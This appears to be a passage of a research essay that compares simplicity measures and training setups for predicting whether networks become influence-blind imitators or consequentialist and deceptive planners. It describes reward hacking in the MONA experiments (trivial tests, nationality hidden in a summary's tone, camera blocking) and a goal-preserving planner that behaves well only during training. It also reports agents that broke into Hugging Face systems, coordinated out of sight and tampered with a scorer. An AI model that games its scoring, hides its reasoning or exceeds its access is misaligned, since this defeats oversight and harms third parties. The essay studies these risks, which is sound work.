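Volume is measured per function, so it includes every setting of the weights that produces the same outputs, whatever the mechanism. On fixed records the four candidates compute the same function and so have the same volume. They differ only on inputs where influence is possible, such as the case of the office manager who would adopt reply C if it appeared in a draft but would otherwise most likely write A.

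| Candidate | Fixed records | Manager reads the draft, during training | Manager reads the draft, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitator | A | A | A |
| Link-cutting planner | A | A | A |
| Same-goal full planner | A | C | C |
| Other-goal full planner | A | C | Whatever serves its goal |

The table assumes that the link-cutting planner's prior gives C a low probability, and that the other-goal planner still gains from a match during training. The direct imitator and the link-cutting planner then compute the same function even where the manager reacts, so their volumes add together.

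Suppose the direct imitator has a volume of 10^(−100), the link-cutting planner 10^(−115), the same-goal planner 10^(−106) and the other-goal planner 10^(−104). The settings that reply A to the manager then have a total volume of almost exactly 10^(−100), and those that reply C about 10^(−104). Blind behaviour is 10,000 times more probable, although the link-cutting planner has the smallest volume of the four. If no network could implement the direct imitator, replying C would be about 10^11 times more probable than replying A. Only the largest volume for each reply matters, so it makes no difference how much an explicit cut reduces the volume, as long as a network can be blind without one.

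This reasoning depends only on outputs. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) proposes that a Bayesian learner can also favour some internal algorithms over others, because the algorithm affects the geometry of the loss. Two settings of the weights can give identical outputs and still have different learning coefficients, since small changes to the weights raise the loss more in one than in the other. The four candidates could then have different odds even on fixed records. Unlike the direct imitator, a planner has weights that carry out a search, and these can't change much without making its outputs wrong.

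The weights that make the link-cutting planner's cut can be changed little by little until the links are whole again. On fixed records the outputs stay the same throughout, provided the halfway stages don't garble the prediction. Many nearby weight settings therefore have the same loss but a cut that no longer works, so the local learning coefficient, which is calculated from the loss on those records, does not count the precision that the cut requires. Bushnaq uses a stricter volume, which includes only weights that give nearly the same outputs on every possible input. That volume does count the precision, because a broken cut changes what the planner does when people react. If a working cut takes 37 bits, only about one in 137 billion of the weight settings around the two planners has one.

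Scherlis and Belrose found a simple form of the same freedom in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Some pixels are never used in their test images, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the results. If no training record contains a sign that a person will read the output first, the weights that respond to that sign can also take any value. Random values would probably change the output arbitrarily and would rarely produce a skilful choice of C. Pretraining on text full of people reacting to one another would remove much of this freedom.

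### What might raise a procedure's volume

A procedure should have more volume if it needs few precisely set weights. A weight that must stay within a thousandth of its range reduces the volume by a factor of about 1,000, or 10 bits, while a weight that can take any value doesn't reduce it. Forty extra weights that must be this precise make a procedure about 10^120 times less probable. If the network can place the same mechanism in a thousand positions, the volume increases by about 10 bits.

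Reusing the world model should also help. Predicting people already requires precise weights in the world model, so a procedure that uses them needs additional precise weights only for the connections. As with description length, the full planners share this benefit only if other parts of the network can use the planning machinery inside its model of the human.

The other-goal planner may gain volume from a different kind of freedom, because its goal can vary. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* imagined a program that ends with "The goal is" and takes whatever random bits follow as its goal. Since many goals give a planner a reason to perform well in training, the weights that store the other-goal planner's goal could vary widely, while the same-goal planner's must specify a goal that matches the human's. Belrose and Pope object that networks are unlikely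 to keep their goals in a separate slot, because a planner that can accept any goal has to carry information that is useless for its task. Both planners take their influence into account, so this dispute affects the volume of influence-blind behaviour only if the extra freedom gives the other-goal planner more volume than the direct imitator.

Belrose and Pope also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour in response to a subtle cue. A milder version of this argument applies to influence-blindness. A full planner changes its reply from A to C when it learns that the manager will read the draft, which may be a small detail of the input, while the direct imitator still replies A. If networks have this tendency because such functions take up more of parameter space, the tendency counts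 in favour of blindness.

These are all conjectures. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the probabilities of small logical functions and of image classifications, Lau and colleagues estimated learning coefficients for linear networks, image models and language models, and Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volumes of trained networks. None of them set out to compare a myopic solution with a non-myopic one, though others may have.

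Such a comparison would need two networks that imitate the same records equally well, one by direct prediction and one by search. The method of Lau and colleagues disturbs the weights around each solution and measures the average rise in loss. The estimate of λ is that rise multiplied by n/ln n, where n is the number of records. With a million records, a difference of 2 between the networks' λ estimates would mean their average rises differed by about 0.000028 nats. One would also have to know that the second network searches, which cannot be determined from its outputs on the records.

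## The view that the training setup decides, not a simplicity measure

Simplicity can only decide the outcome between procedures that training scores equally. On one view, such ties are less common than the arguments about simplicity assume. If a system's outputs change the data that its developers score it on, taking that influence into account can raise or lower its score, and training will respond to the difference. A few examples of this kind can be enough. In the Bayesian calculation with learning coefficients, fewer than a hundred in a million cancelled a large advantage in volume. Someone who holds this view would predict a network's decision procedure from how its developers collect data and assign credit for results, before asking which procedure is simpler.

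### A forecast that changes the outcome

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, and depositors' reactions move the true probability to q = 0.3 + 0.5p. The forecaster's expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

Retraining that ignores the depositors' reactions sets each new forecast to the failure rate observed under the last one. Starting from 0.3, the next forecasts are 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625, each halving the remaining distance to 0.6. At p = 0.6, the forecast equals the failure rate, so retraining no longer changes it. The expected error there is 0.24. A forecaster that accounts for its influence publishes p = 1. Banks then fail 80% of the time, so the forecast is 20 points too high, but the expected error falls to 0.20 because the outcome is easier to predict.

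| Forecast | Failure rate once published | Error when published | Error on records collected under a forecast of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In the last two columns, scoring forecasts against old records penalises a forecast of 1, while publishing forecasts and then scoring them against the results rewards it. With about 420 published forecasts each of 0.6 and 1, the difference of 0.04 in their average scores would be about twice its standard error. Either scoring method determines which forecast is favoured without a preference for simplicity.

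A link-cutting planner behaves much like the retrained forecaster. It averages the depositors' reactions over its prior on its own forecasts, so it publishes 0.55 if that prior has a mean of 0.5, and 0.6 if the mean is 0.6.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. A model is performatively optimal if none has a lower loss when each is tested on the data its own use produces. In the bank example, the stable forecast is 0.6 and the optimal one is 1. They prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere) and the data do not react too sharply to changes in the model. Under similar conditions,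 the stable and optimal points lie close together.

Their own example is a biased coin with a lean of μ, to which the forecast adds a further lean of strength ε. The stable forecast differs from one half by μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one by μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.4, the stable forecast is about 0.58 and the optimal one is about 0.75. The bank example is the same coin with ε = 0.5, slightly beyond the range they allow, which is why its optimal forecast is 1.

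The two points differ, so the developer's choice of method matters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) uses repeated retraining to find a stable classifier. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that a stable solution can be far from optimal, and develop algorithms that minimise the loss after the data have changed in response to the model. Repeated retraining leads to the forecast that a procedure would make if it ignored its own influence, while these algorithms lead to the forecast it would make if it took that influence into account.

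However, a full planner can avoid the penalty on old records if it can tell that they are old. It would then forecast 0.6 on the records, where its output changes nothing, and 1 when it publishes. This ties it with the blind forecaster during training, so simplicity becomes relevant again.

### Learners that were meant to be short-sighted

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study when a learner will change its own future data to improve its performance. They call an incentive to do this present if the change would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training. An incentive can be present but hidden from the learner.

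They built two small tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes the first number's variance from the expected error in the next. It therefore lowers the total expected error over two rounds if that variance is large enough, but it never lowers the expected error in the round when it is made.

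The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount rate to zero so that the learning rule counts only the current reward. They expected the agent to defect.

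Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The performance measure stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed, either by making false predictions to get easier data or by cooperating with their future selves. More frequent copying also led to more failures.

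Part of the explanation is that the outer loop selects over a longer period than the inner one. When Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop, which maximised total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with intervals of one step. They hypothesise that this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to have a higher reward, and the outer loop copies it.

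Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in a similar way without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly defected after defecting, for a reward of −1/2, and cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0. Its value estimates for the two actions therefore stayed close, although defecting gives a higher reward in any given round.

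The prisoner's dilemma test is unusually good evidence that the training setup decides, because simplicity cannot explain its results. In the main version, a single number determines the agent's probability of defecting, so a cooperator and a defector run the same program in the same time on the same circuit. They also have equal volume, because the number's starting value comes from a bell curve centred on zero, which makes them equally probable at the start. But the test cannot show whether the setup would outweigh a real difference in simplicity, because the two don't differ in simplicity. The cooperating agent also has no world model and never plans or calculates its influence, so training has selected behaviour that exploits influence without selecting a fully consequentialist procedure.

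In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop improved accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in which kinds of user stayed. Such changes are built into the simulation, since showing an article always increases interest in its topic. The outer loop made them faster and larger, but only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit another. This reduced failures in the two small tests to nearly the level of ordinary learning, except that cooperation reached 20% in some runs with small populations. Moving learners did not work well in the recommender.

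### Newcomb's problem as a training environment

The difference between selecting actions and selecting whole policies also appears in a theoretical result from Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021). In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, they study environments that respond to an agent's policy (how probable it makes each action) as well as to the action it takes. In their example, other drivers treat a self-driving car like any other car if it drives carefully on randomly chosen days, but start cutting it off if they learn that it always drives carefully.

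The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take one opaque box, or that box and a transparent one. A predictor who knows the agent's policy fills the opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave the transparent one. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, one-boxing earns 10 if the opaque box is full and nothing otherwise, while two-boxing earns 15 or 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability x, the box is full with probability x, and the average reward is

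x · 10x + (1 − x)(5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x.

Always one-boxing is therefore the best policy, earning 10, compared with 5 for always two-boxing. But for any fixed x, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues consider agents that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such an agent explores enough for its estimates to become accurate, and its policy converges, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses is the best one given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the agent cannot settle on one-boxing, which is the best policy. The learning rule holds the predictor's expectation fixed when comparing actions, which leaves out the policy's effect on what is in the box. Retraining stops at a forecast of 0.6 for a similar reason.

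The theorem applies to tables of values and to neural networks, if the estimates become accurate. Under those conditions, a simpler one-boxing policy has no advantage. But with less exploration, the agent may never learn what two-boxing would earn, and one-boxing can persist. Some environments prevent the agent from settling on any policy. If Death goes to whichever city the agent is more likely to choose, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An agent that mostly takes its currently favoured action never does that.

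Other researchers have shown that learners that assign values directly to policies can find the best one. Population-based training also compares whole learners, which helps explain why it produced cooperation in an environment where action-by-action learning produced defection. Bell and colleagues' result covers only learners that estimate action values. They leave other kinds, such as those that adjust a policy directly, to later work.

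### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers can also try to remove an incentive on purpose. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses a policy to maximise the current reward plus the rewards that follow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares this with "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which maximises only the current reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to take steps towards distant ends, but only steps that look promising to the overseer in advance.

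Two of their experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both had two steps.

In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward if the tests were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem, and another if its code passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

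In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made the loan decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and to use the summary's tone to decide. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed the nationality in otherwise identical applications. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

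A third experiment used a grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game after the first box unless the agent has blocked its view with another box. An agent that optimised over a long enough horizon blocked the camera and scored twice, while one that optimised a single step did not.

In the language-model experiments, the two methods started from the same model and used the same rewards, and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first. A general bias in the network toward one kind of procedure would apply to both methods, so it can't explain their different results. The researchers also confirmed that in the programming experiment, models trained with either method tried the exploit during training, and that only ordinary training reinforced it.

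MONA does not make an agent fully influence-blind. As with time-limited myopia generally, the agent can still gain by misleading whoever approves its current action. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and add that removing the incentive for a behaviour from training does not guarantee that the model lacks that behaviour. The kind of approval also matters. In one variant, they let a frozen copy of the model complete the loan decision and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The model again encoded nationality in the summary, although it was still trained on one step at a time.

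### Preparing for later words

When a language model predicts a token, it can use what it computed at earlier ones. Ordinary training therefore adjusts the computation at each token partly to reduce errors at later tokens. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked whether this makes models compute things that don't help with the next token but help with later ones, which they call pre-caching. The alternative is that whatever helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. To distinguish these explanations, they trained some models "myopically", so that errors at later tokens did not adjust the computation at earlier ones.

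They first designed a task that rewards preparation. At each position, the model sees a random number and must sometimes output a sum of ten values, each calculated from one of the previous ten numbers. Calculating one value per position and storing it is much easier than calculating all ten at once. When the sum was required 30% of the time, a small transformer with ordinary training had an average loss of 0.003, after scaling for how often the sum was needed. The same network with myopic training had a loss of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. With ordinary training, the network learned to prepare even when the sum was required only 1% of the time.

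The difference was much smaller on real text. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier tokens at all reached 5.33, so blocking the adjustments removed only about 6% of the benefit of context. In tests on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the difference grew with size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also finds that a model's internal state mainly carries information about the next few tokens on some tasks, but carries information about much later ones on others.

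These results show that models can learn to prepare for later steps even on fixed data, if the training method passes credit back to earlier calculations. A fixed text therefore doesn't by itself ensure that the model's calculations at each token will serve only that token. The results don't show that language models take their influence on people into account, because nothing the model computes can change the later tokens in a fixed text.

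### What the network learns first

Even a complete description of the data and rewards may not determine the outcome, because what a network learns early can affect what it learns later. Hubinger's 2022 analysis comparing the lengths of goals treated this path dependence as a separate case. If path dependence is low, training reaches much the same kind of model whatever the order of learning, and a general preference for simplicity or speed can decide which kind, but if it is high, predicting the outcome requires following the likely sequence of events in training.

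In Hubinger's high-path-dependence case, a model starts with a rough proxy for the goal its trainers want. Suppose the proxy gives the right output on 95% of examples. While the model pursues the proxy, it makes errors on the other 5%, and training adjusts the goal to remove them. If this adjustment is complete before the model understands that it is in training, the model has the intended goal by then. But if the model understands this earlier, and cares about what happens after training, it has a reason to produce the right output on every example to preserve its proxy. Training then has no errors to remove, so it no longer corrects the goal. The same data and network can thus produce either the same-goal full planner or the other-goal full planner.

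Both of these planners take their influence into account, so Hubinger's case does not directly concern influence-blindness. A similar effect could arise if a network learns from fixed records before it deals with people. The office manager, for example, would never think of reply C but would usually adopt it from a draft. A network that has first become a direct imitator will hardly ever draft C. If it drafts C once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is a 61% chance that it never does so in 5,000 rounds with the manager, and so never receives the reward for it. If it drafts C once in 100 attempts, it will try C about 50 times in those rounds and can learn that C is rewarded.

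Two experiments give some evidence that starting points matter in this way. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model gained from mentioning nationality openly. Under ordinary training, it still hid nationality in the tone of the summary. They think the model's existing tendency not to mention nationality limited what it tried. In Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning experiment, the same algorithm in the same environment learned to defect in two runs and kept cooperating in three, depending on the random seed.

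### Agents that studied their scorer

Redwood Research has proposed a "behavioral selection model" of how training shapes an AI's motivations. On this model, we should expect an AI to have patterns of thought that lead it to behave in ways that cause training to keep those patterns. Several motivations can meet this condition, including a desire for reward itself and, as in the other-goal full planner, a long-term goal that reward helps achieve. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, and adds that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change as the AI reflects on them.

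A recent incident shows how hard it is to infer from behaviour what produced it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the research nonprofit METR, describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents quickly found a general way to cheat on the test, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept cheated answers. According to *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026), the attack became part of the agents' research into the scoring system.

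Agents that study how a system scores them and try to change the result are choosing outputs for their effects, but that alone does not make them fully consequentialist. LCDT only cuts links to agents, so an LCDT planner could still tamper with an automatic scorer, which is a mechanism rather than an agent. The agents' coordination is harder to reconcile with LCDT, because an LCDT planner would not expect its messages to change what other agents do.

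The incident provides even less evidence about simplicity. To learn which measure was at work, we would need to know that an influence-blind procedure had scored equally well in training and lost anyway. If training rewarded successful cheating, the influence-blind procedure would have scored worse, and simplicity would not be needed to explain the result. If it did not, the behaviour might have arisen because a short program could produce it by reusing an existing planner, or because a large volume of weights implements some related procedure. The agents also wrote out reasoning and exchanged messages, so the limit on how much planning fits into one pass through a network would not have stopped them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine, among other questions, whether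 such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

### The reply from pretraining

Someone who thinks that simplicity decides can accept these experiments and reply that they concern the wrong stage of training. A language model first learns from text that people have already written, so, as with the fixed records of human behaviour, it gains nothing by taking its influence into account. Krueger and colleagues say that a learner has no incentive to shift the data when it predicts independent examples from a fixed distribution. In Perdomo and colleagues' theory, the stable and optimal points coincide if the data do not depend on the model. In the bank example, if the failure rate were 0.6 whatever the forecast, both forecasters would publish 0.6.

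According to this reply, simplicity determines which procedure the model learns in pretraining, and later training starts from that procedure. High path dependence would strengthen the reply, because the procedure learned in pretraining affects what the model tries afterwards. Simplicity could also matter in later training when several motivations earn the same reward, as the behavioral selection model allows.

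How far the reply extends depends on how much later training changes the model. The MONA experiments began with a pretrained model, and ordinary reinforcement learning still taught it to influence its own later scores. Over a longer period, models may also affect the data used to pretrain their successors. If a company trains each model on text that people wrote after using the previous one, this resembles repeated retraining, which leads towards the stable point and so still favours blindness. Selection among finished models can have the opposite effect. A company that tries ten versions of a chatbot on live users and keeps the one with the best ratings is running an outer loop, and may select a version that changes its users, even if every version learned only from fixed text.

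## Where the rankings agree and where they flip

Simplicity has the best chance of deciding the outcome in pretraining on fixed text, but the four candidates rank differently under different measures. The table lists the invented counts for each measure, where lower numbers mean simpler.

| Measure | Direct imitator | Link-cutting planner | Same-goal full planner | Other-goal full planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
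| Description length in bits, planner available | 32 | 89 | 52 | 24 |
| Description length in bits, planner new | 32 | 275 | 238 | 210 |
| Running time in steps, 2 actions | 10 | 72 | 22 | 222 |
| Running time in steps, 50 actions | 10 | 120 | 550 | 750 |
| Circuit size in units, 50 actions | 10 | 120 | 550 | 750 |
| Circuit size in units, 50 actions, human simulated once | 10 | 120 | 60 | 260 |
| Circuit depth in layers, 1 exchange | 10 | 14 | 12 | 12–22 |
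| Circuit depth in layers, 3 exchanges | 10 | 14 or 38 | 36 | 36–46 |
| Parameter-space volume, fixed records | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Parameter-space volume, people react | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Only two of the six pairs of candidates keep the same order in every row that ranks them. The direct imitator is simpler than both the link-cutting planner and the same-goal full planner. Both planners add a search to the imitator's prediction, so changing the invented numbers would affect the margins but not the order, unless the language or the architecture already had such a planner built in.

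The other-goal full planner is shorter than the direct imitator if a planner is available, but the direct imitator is simpler in every other row that gives the two an order. The other-goal full planner is always 28 bits shorter than the same-goal planner but takes 200 more steps. It is also 65 bits shorter than the link-cutting planner but slower in every running-time row, and either of the two may be shallower.

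The link-cutting planner and the same-goal full planner differ only in influence-blindness, and their order is the least stable of any pair. The full planner is 37 bits shorter. Which one runs faster depends on the number of actions. Which has the smaller circuit depends on whether the network simulates the human once or 50 times, and which has the shallower circuit depends on how far ahead the planners look and what the network has stored. Running time, circuit size and depth can therefore each favour either planner.

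Volume does not rank the four procedures on fixed records, because they all compute the same function there. When people react, the arguments so far do not establish whether the blind procedures have more volume than the full planners.

### Trading bits for steps

Training may respond to length and time together. The computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a way to put them on one scale. As Filan and colleagues write it, a program p that runs for t steps costs

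|p| + log₂ t,

and the Levin complexity of a string is the lowest cost of any program that prints it. Doubling the running time costs one bit. Giving each program a weight of 2^(−cost) yields 2^(−|p|)/t, which is their variant of the speed prior.

The same trade-off appears in a search that divides computing time among all programs. In phase i, the search runs each program p of length |p| up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so each extra bit of length halves the number of steps a program gets. With 50 actions and a planner available, the other-goal planner would finish in phase 34, the direct imitator in phase 36, the same-goal planner in phase 62 and the link-cutting planner in phase 96. Description length alone gives the same order.

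The same-goal planner takes 4.6 times as many steps as the link-cutting planner, which reduces its 37-bit lead by only 2.2 bits. The other-goal planner takes 75 times as many steps as the direct imitator, which reduces its lead from 8 bits to 1.8 and its odds from 256 to one to about 3.4 to one. Schmidhuber's original speed prior counts length double, so the other-goal planner leads the imitator by 9.8 bits, more than the 8 bits under a prior that ignores speed.

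With 215 or more actions, the direct imitator overtakes the other-goal planner under Levin's formula. But the same-goal planner never takes more than 11 times as many steps as the link-cutting planner, however many actions they compare, so running time can reduce its 37-bit lead by at most 3.5 bits. A lead of that size disappears only if the difference in running time grows exponentially. Suppose the same-goal planner searched every sequence of actions over several rounds, with 50 actions in each. Every additional round would shrink its lead by another 5.6 bits, so the lead would last for about seven rounds, by which point the planner would be comparing nearly a trillion sequences.

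A penalty can instead add c bits per step, for a total of |p| + c·t. Two procedures tie when c equals their difference in bits divided by their difference in steps. For the same-goal and link-cutting planners, this is 37/430, or about 0.086 bits per step. For the other-goal planner and the direct imitator, it is 8/740, or about 0.011. When c is above a pair's tie value, the faster procedure has the lower total.

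| Time penalty | Direct imitator | Link-cutting planner | Same-goal full planner | Other-goal full planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 89.0 | 52.0 | 24.0 |
| One bit per doubling (Levin) | 35.3 | 95.9 | 61.1 | 33.6 |
| 0.01 bits per step | 32.1 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 31.5 |
| 0.05 bits per step | 32.5 | 95.0 | 79.5 | 61.5 |
| 0.1 bits per step | 33.0 | 101.0 | 107.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.2 bits per step | 34.0 | 113.0 | 162.0 | 174.0 |

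The two full planners tie at a penalty of 0.14 bits per step. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* makes this comparison between an honest planner and a simple deceptive one. With these counts, any penalty high enough to favour the honest planner over the deceptive one would favour the link-cutting planner over both.

The cut makes the procedure longer, but with enough actions it also saves running time. The saving offsets the extra length once the penalty on running time reaches about 1.2 bits per step for 10 actions, or 0.019 for 200. With seven actions or fewer, the same-goal planner is shorter and at least as fast, so no penalty on running time can make the procedure with the cut rank as simpler.

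The result can also depend on whether the penalty applies to the running time for one record or for the whole training set. A training set of a million records multiplies every running time by a million. This leaves all the leads unchanged under Levin's formula, but if each step carries a fixed penalty, the break-even penalties fall by a factor of a million.

A hard limit on running time instead excludes any procedure that exceeds it, and the rest are ranked by description length alone. With 50 actions, a limit between 120 and 549 steps leaves only the direct imitator and the link-cutting planner. From 550 steps, the same-goal planner also fits, and it is shorter than the link-cutting planner. From 750 steps, the other-goal planner fits too and is the shortest of all. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers the claim that a sharp speed prior might "squeeze out" the extra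 thinking that deception requires. A limit of 600 steps would do that here by excluding the other-goal planner, but it would leave the same-goal planner, a full planner that still exploits its influence on people.

There is no agreed penalty for each step, though circuit size sets one automatically. At about 24 bits per gate, a step that needs at least one gate has a penalty of at least 24 bits, nearly 300 times the break-even value of 0.086 bits. But in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger sees no clear reason why the particular balance set by circuit size should be the one that prevents deception.

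Carlsmith's rough estimate of the resources scheming requires suggests giving speed much more weight relative to parameters. He compares steps and parameters as shares of what a network has available. If equal shares count equally, one of 10,000 steps is worth as much as 100 million of a trillion parameters. At one bit per parameter, that weight is over a billion times the break-even value. However, Carlsmith counts sequential steps, and a same-goal planner that looks only one exchange ahead needs fewer of these than the link-cutting planner (12 layers against 14). In that case, giving speed more weight favours full consequentialism.

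### Flips with the measure held fixed

Even when description length is the only measure, whether influence-blindness is simpler depends on which procedures are compared. The blind procedure is 20 bits shorter when the direct imitator is compared with the same-goal planner, but 65 bits longer when the link-cutting planner is compared with the other-goal planner. Each row of the next table changes one part of the comparison and keeps the measure the same.

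| What changes | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| The influence-blind procedure, compared with the same-goal planner | Direct imitator: 20 bits shorter | Link-cutting planner: 37 bits longer |
| The planning routine, for the direct imitator compared with the other-goal planner | Already in the world model: imitator 8 bits longer | Not in the world model: imitator 178 bits shorter |
| The full planner's goal, compared with the direct imitator | Another goal: imitator 8 bits longer | The training goal: imitator 20 bits shorter |

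*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes another influence-blind procedure besides the direct imitator and the link-cutting planner. Nash LCDT makes the same cuts as the link-cutting planner, then assumes that the other agents will do whatever is worst for the planner. Hubinger and Shimi rejected it partly because such a pessimistic planner seemed unlikely to be competitive. Nash LCDT doesn't need a prior over its own actions, but it has to search for the worst response, so its length and running time would differ from those of the other two. We therefore can't place "myopic" or "influence-blind" models in the ranking without specifying which procedure they use.

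Whether a reusable planning routine exists is also disputed. A commenter on *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* objected that its three model planners all call the same goal-neutral routine, and that nobody knows how to train a network to plan in general with the goals kept separate. The author replied that building the goal into the planner as a pile of heuristics would take up more space and strengthen the argument. The objection matters more than the reply for the comparison with the direct imitator, because if the planning inside a network's model of people is inseparable from those people's goals, the counts for a new planner apply and the direct imitator is the shortest procedure.

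The full planner leads the link-cutting planner with either goal, by 37 bits with the training goal and by 65 with another. The goal may also affect how well a planner fits the records. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people who stack bricks for a million years, one out of love for the work and the other to earn money for making paperclips. He suspects that the first would be better at it, because a person who cares about bricks has many tastes and habits suited to the task. If the same is true of AI systems, the other-goal planner would fit the records slightly less well, so simplicity would no longer be deciding between planners that fit equally well. Carlsmith calls this argument speculative and gives it little weight.

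### What conversion between measures guarantees

The choice of measure can change the ranking when two decision procedures differ by only tens of bits. Theorists can convert between many of these measures with bounded error. Those bounds are useful when the quantities are very large, but they are too loose to settle differences this small.

Running a program through an interpreter changes its running time as well as its length. Filan and colleagues note that one may assume the simulation slows the program only polynomially, for instance from t steps to t². Squaring the time doubles log₂ t in Levin's formula. The other-goal planner's score rises from 33.6 to 43.1 bits and the direct imitator's from 35.3 to 38.6, so the imitator becomes the simpler of the two. The same-goal planner remains 32.6 bits simpler than the link-cutting planner, but this gap leaves out the interpreter's length, which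 at several hundred bits is large enough to allow a reversal.

Converting programs to circuits introduces a similar uncertainty. The standard construction lays out the machine's memory as a row of cells, with a new row for every step, and builds each cell from a fixed number of gates. A machine that runs for t steps fills at most t rows of t cells, so the circuit has at most t² gates, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, the limit is 14,400 gates for the link-cutting planner's 120 steps and 302,500 for the same-goal planner's 550. Because these are only upper limits, the link-cutting planner could still take more gates than the same-goal planner, for example 10,000 against 2,000.

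For neural networks, *Proof idea SLT to AIT* and Bushnaq both make the connection through programs with bounded running time and memory. The limit on running time can exclude a slow planner but doesn't penalise one that fits within it. The information needed to describe the network's architecture could also easily exceed the gaps between the candidates.

The loss bounds of Filan and colleagues have a similar limitation. Suppose a sequence comes from a random process whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. If a predictor that knows the process has an expected loss of L after n symbols, then a predictor based on their speed prior has an expected loss at most 2D + 2√(L·D) higher, where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. They could not prove this for Schmidhuber's version, because doubling the weight on length makes the bound too weak. The constant hidden in D depends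 on the process, and an extra 37 bits in a program would be part of that constant. In any case, a bound on prediction error cannot show which of the four candidates produces the predictions, because all four make identical predictions on fixed records.

Another of their theorems does concern which programs contribute. If some program can print the first n symbols within f(n) steps, and g(n) grows faster than f(n), then programs that take at least g(n) steps make up a vanishing share of the prior's weight on the sequence as n increases. A planner whose running time kept growing relative to its competitors' would eventually lose almost all its share. But on a million records with 50 actions each, the same-goal planner takes 550 million steps and the link-cutting planner takes 120 million, which is the same ratio of 4.6 as for a single record, so the theorem excludes neither of them.

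## Which measure predicts what training selects

To test which measure training follows, researchers would need a task with two solutions that fit the training data equally well, one simpler by one measure and the other by another. They could then train many networks and count how often each solution appeared. The closest existing experiments usually take a single measure and check whether trained networks are simple by that measure. They give good evidence that training prefers simple solutions of some kind, but the same results would often fit other measures too.

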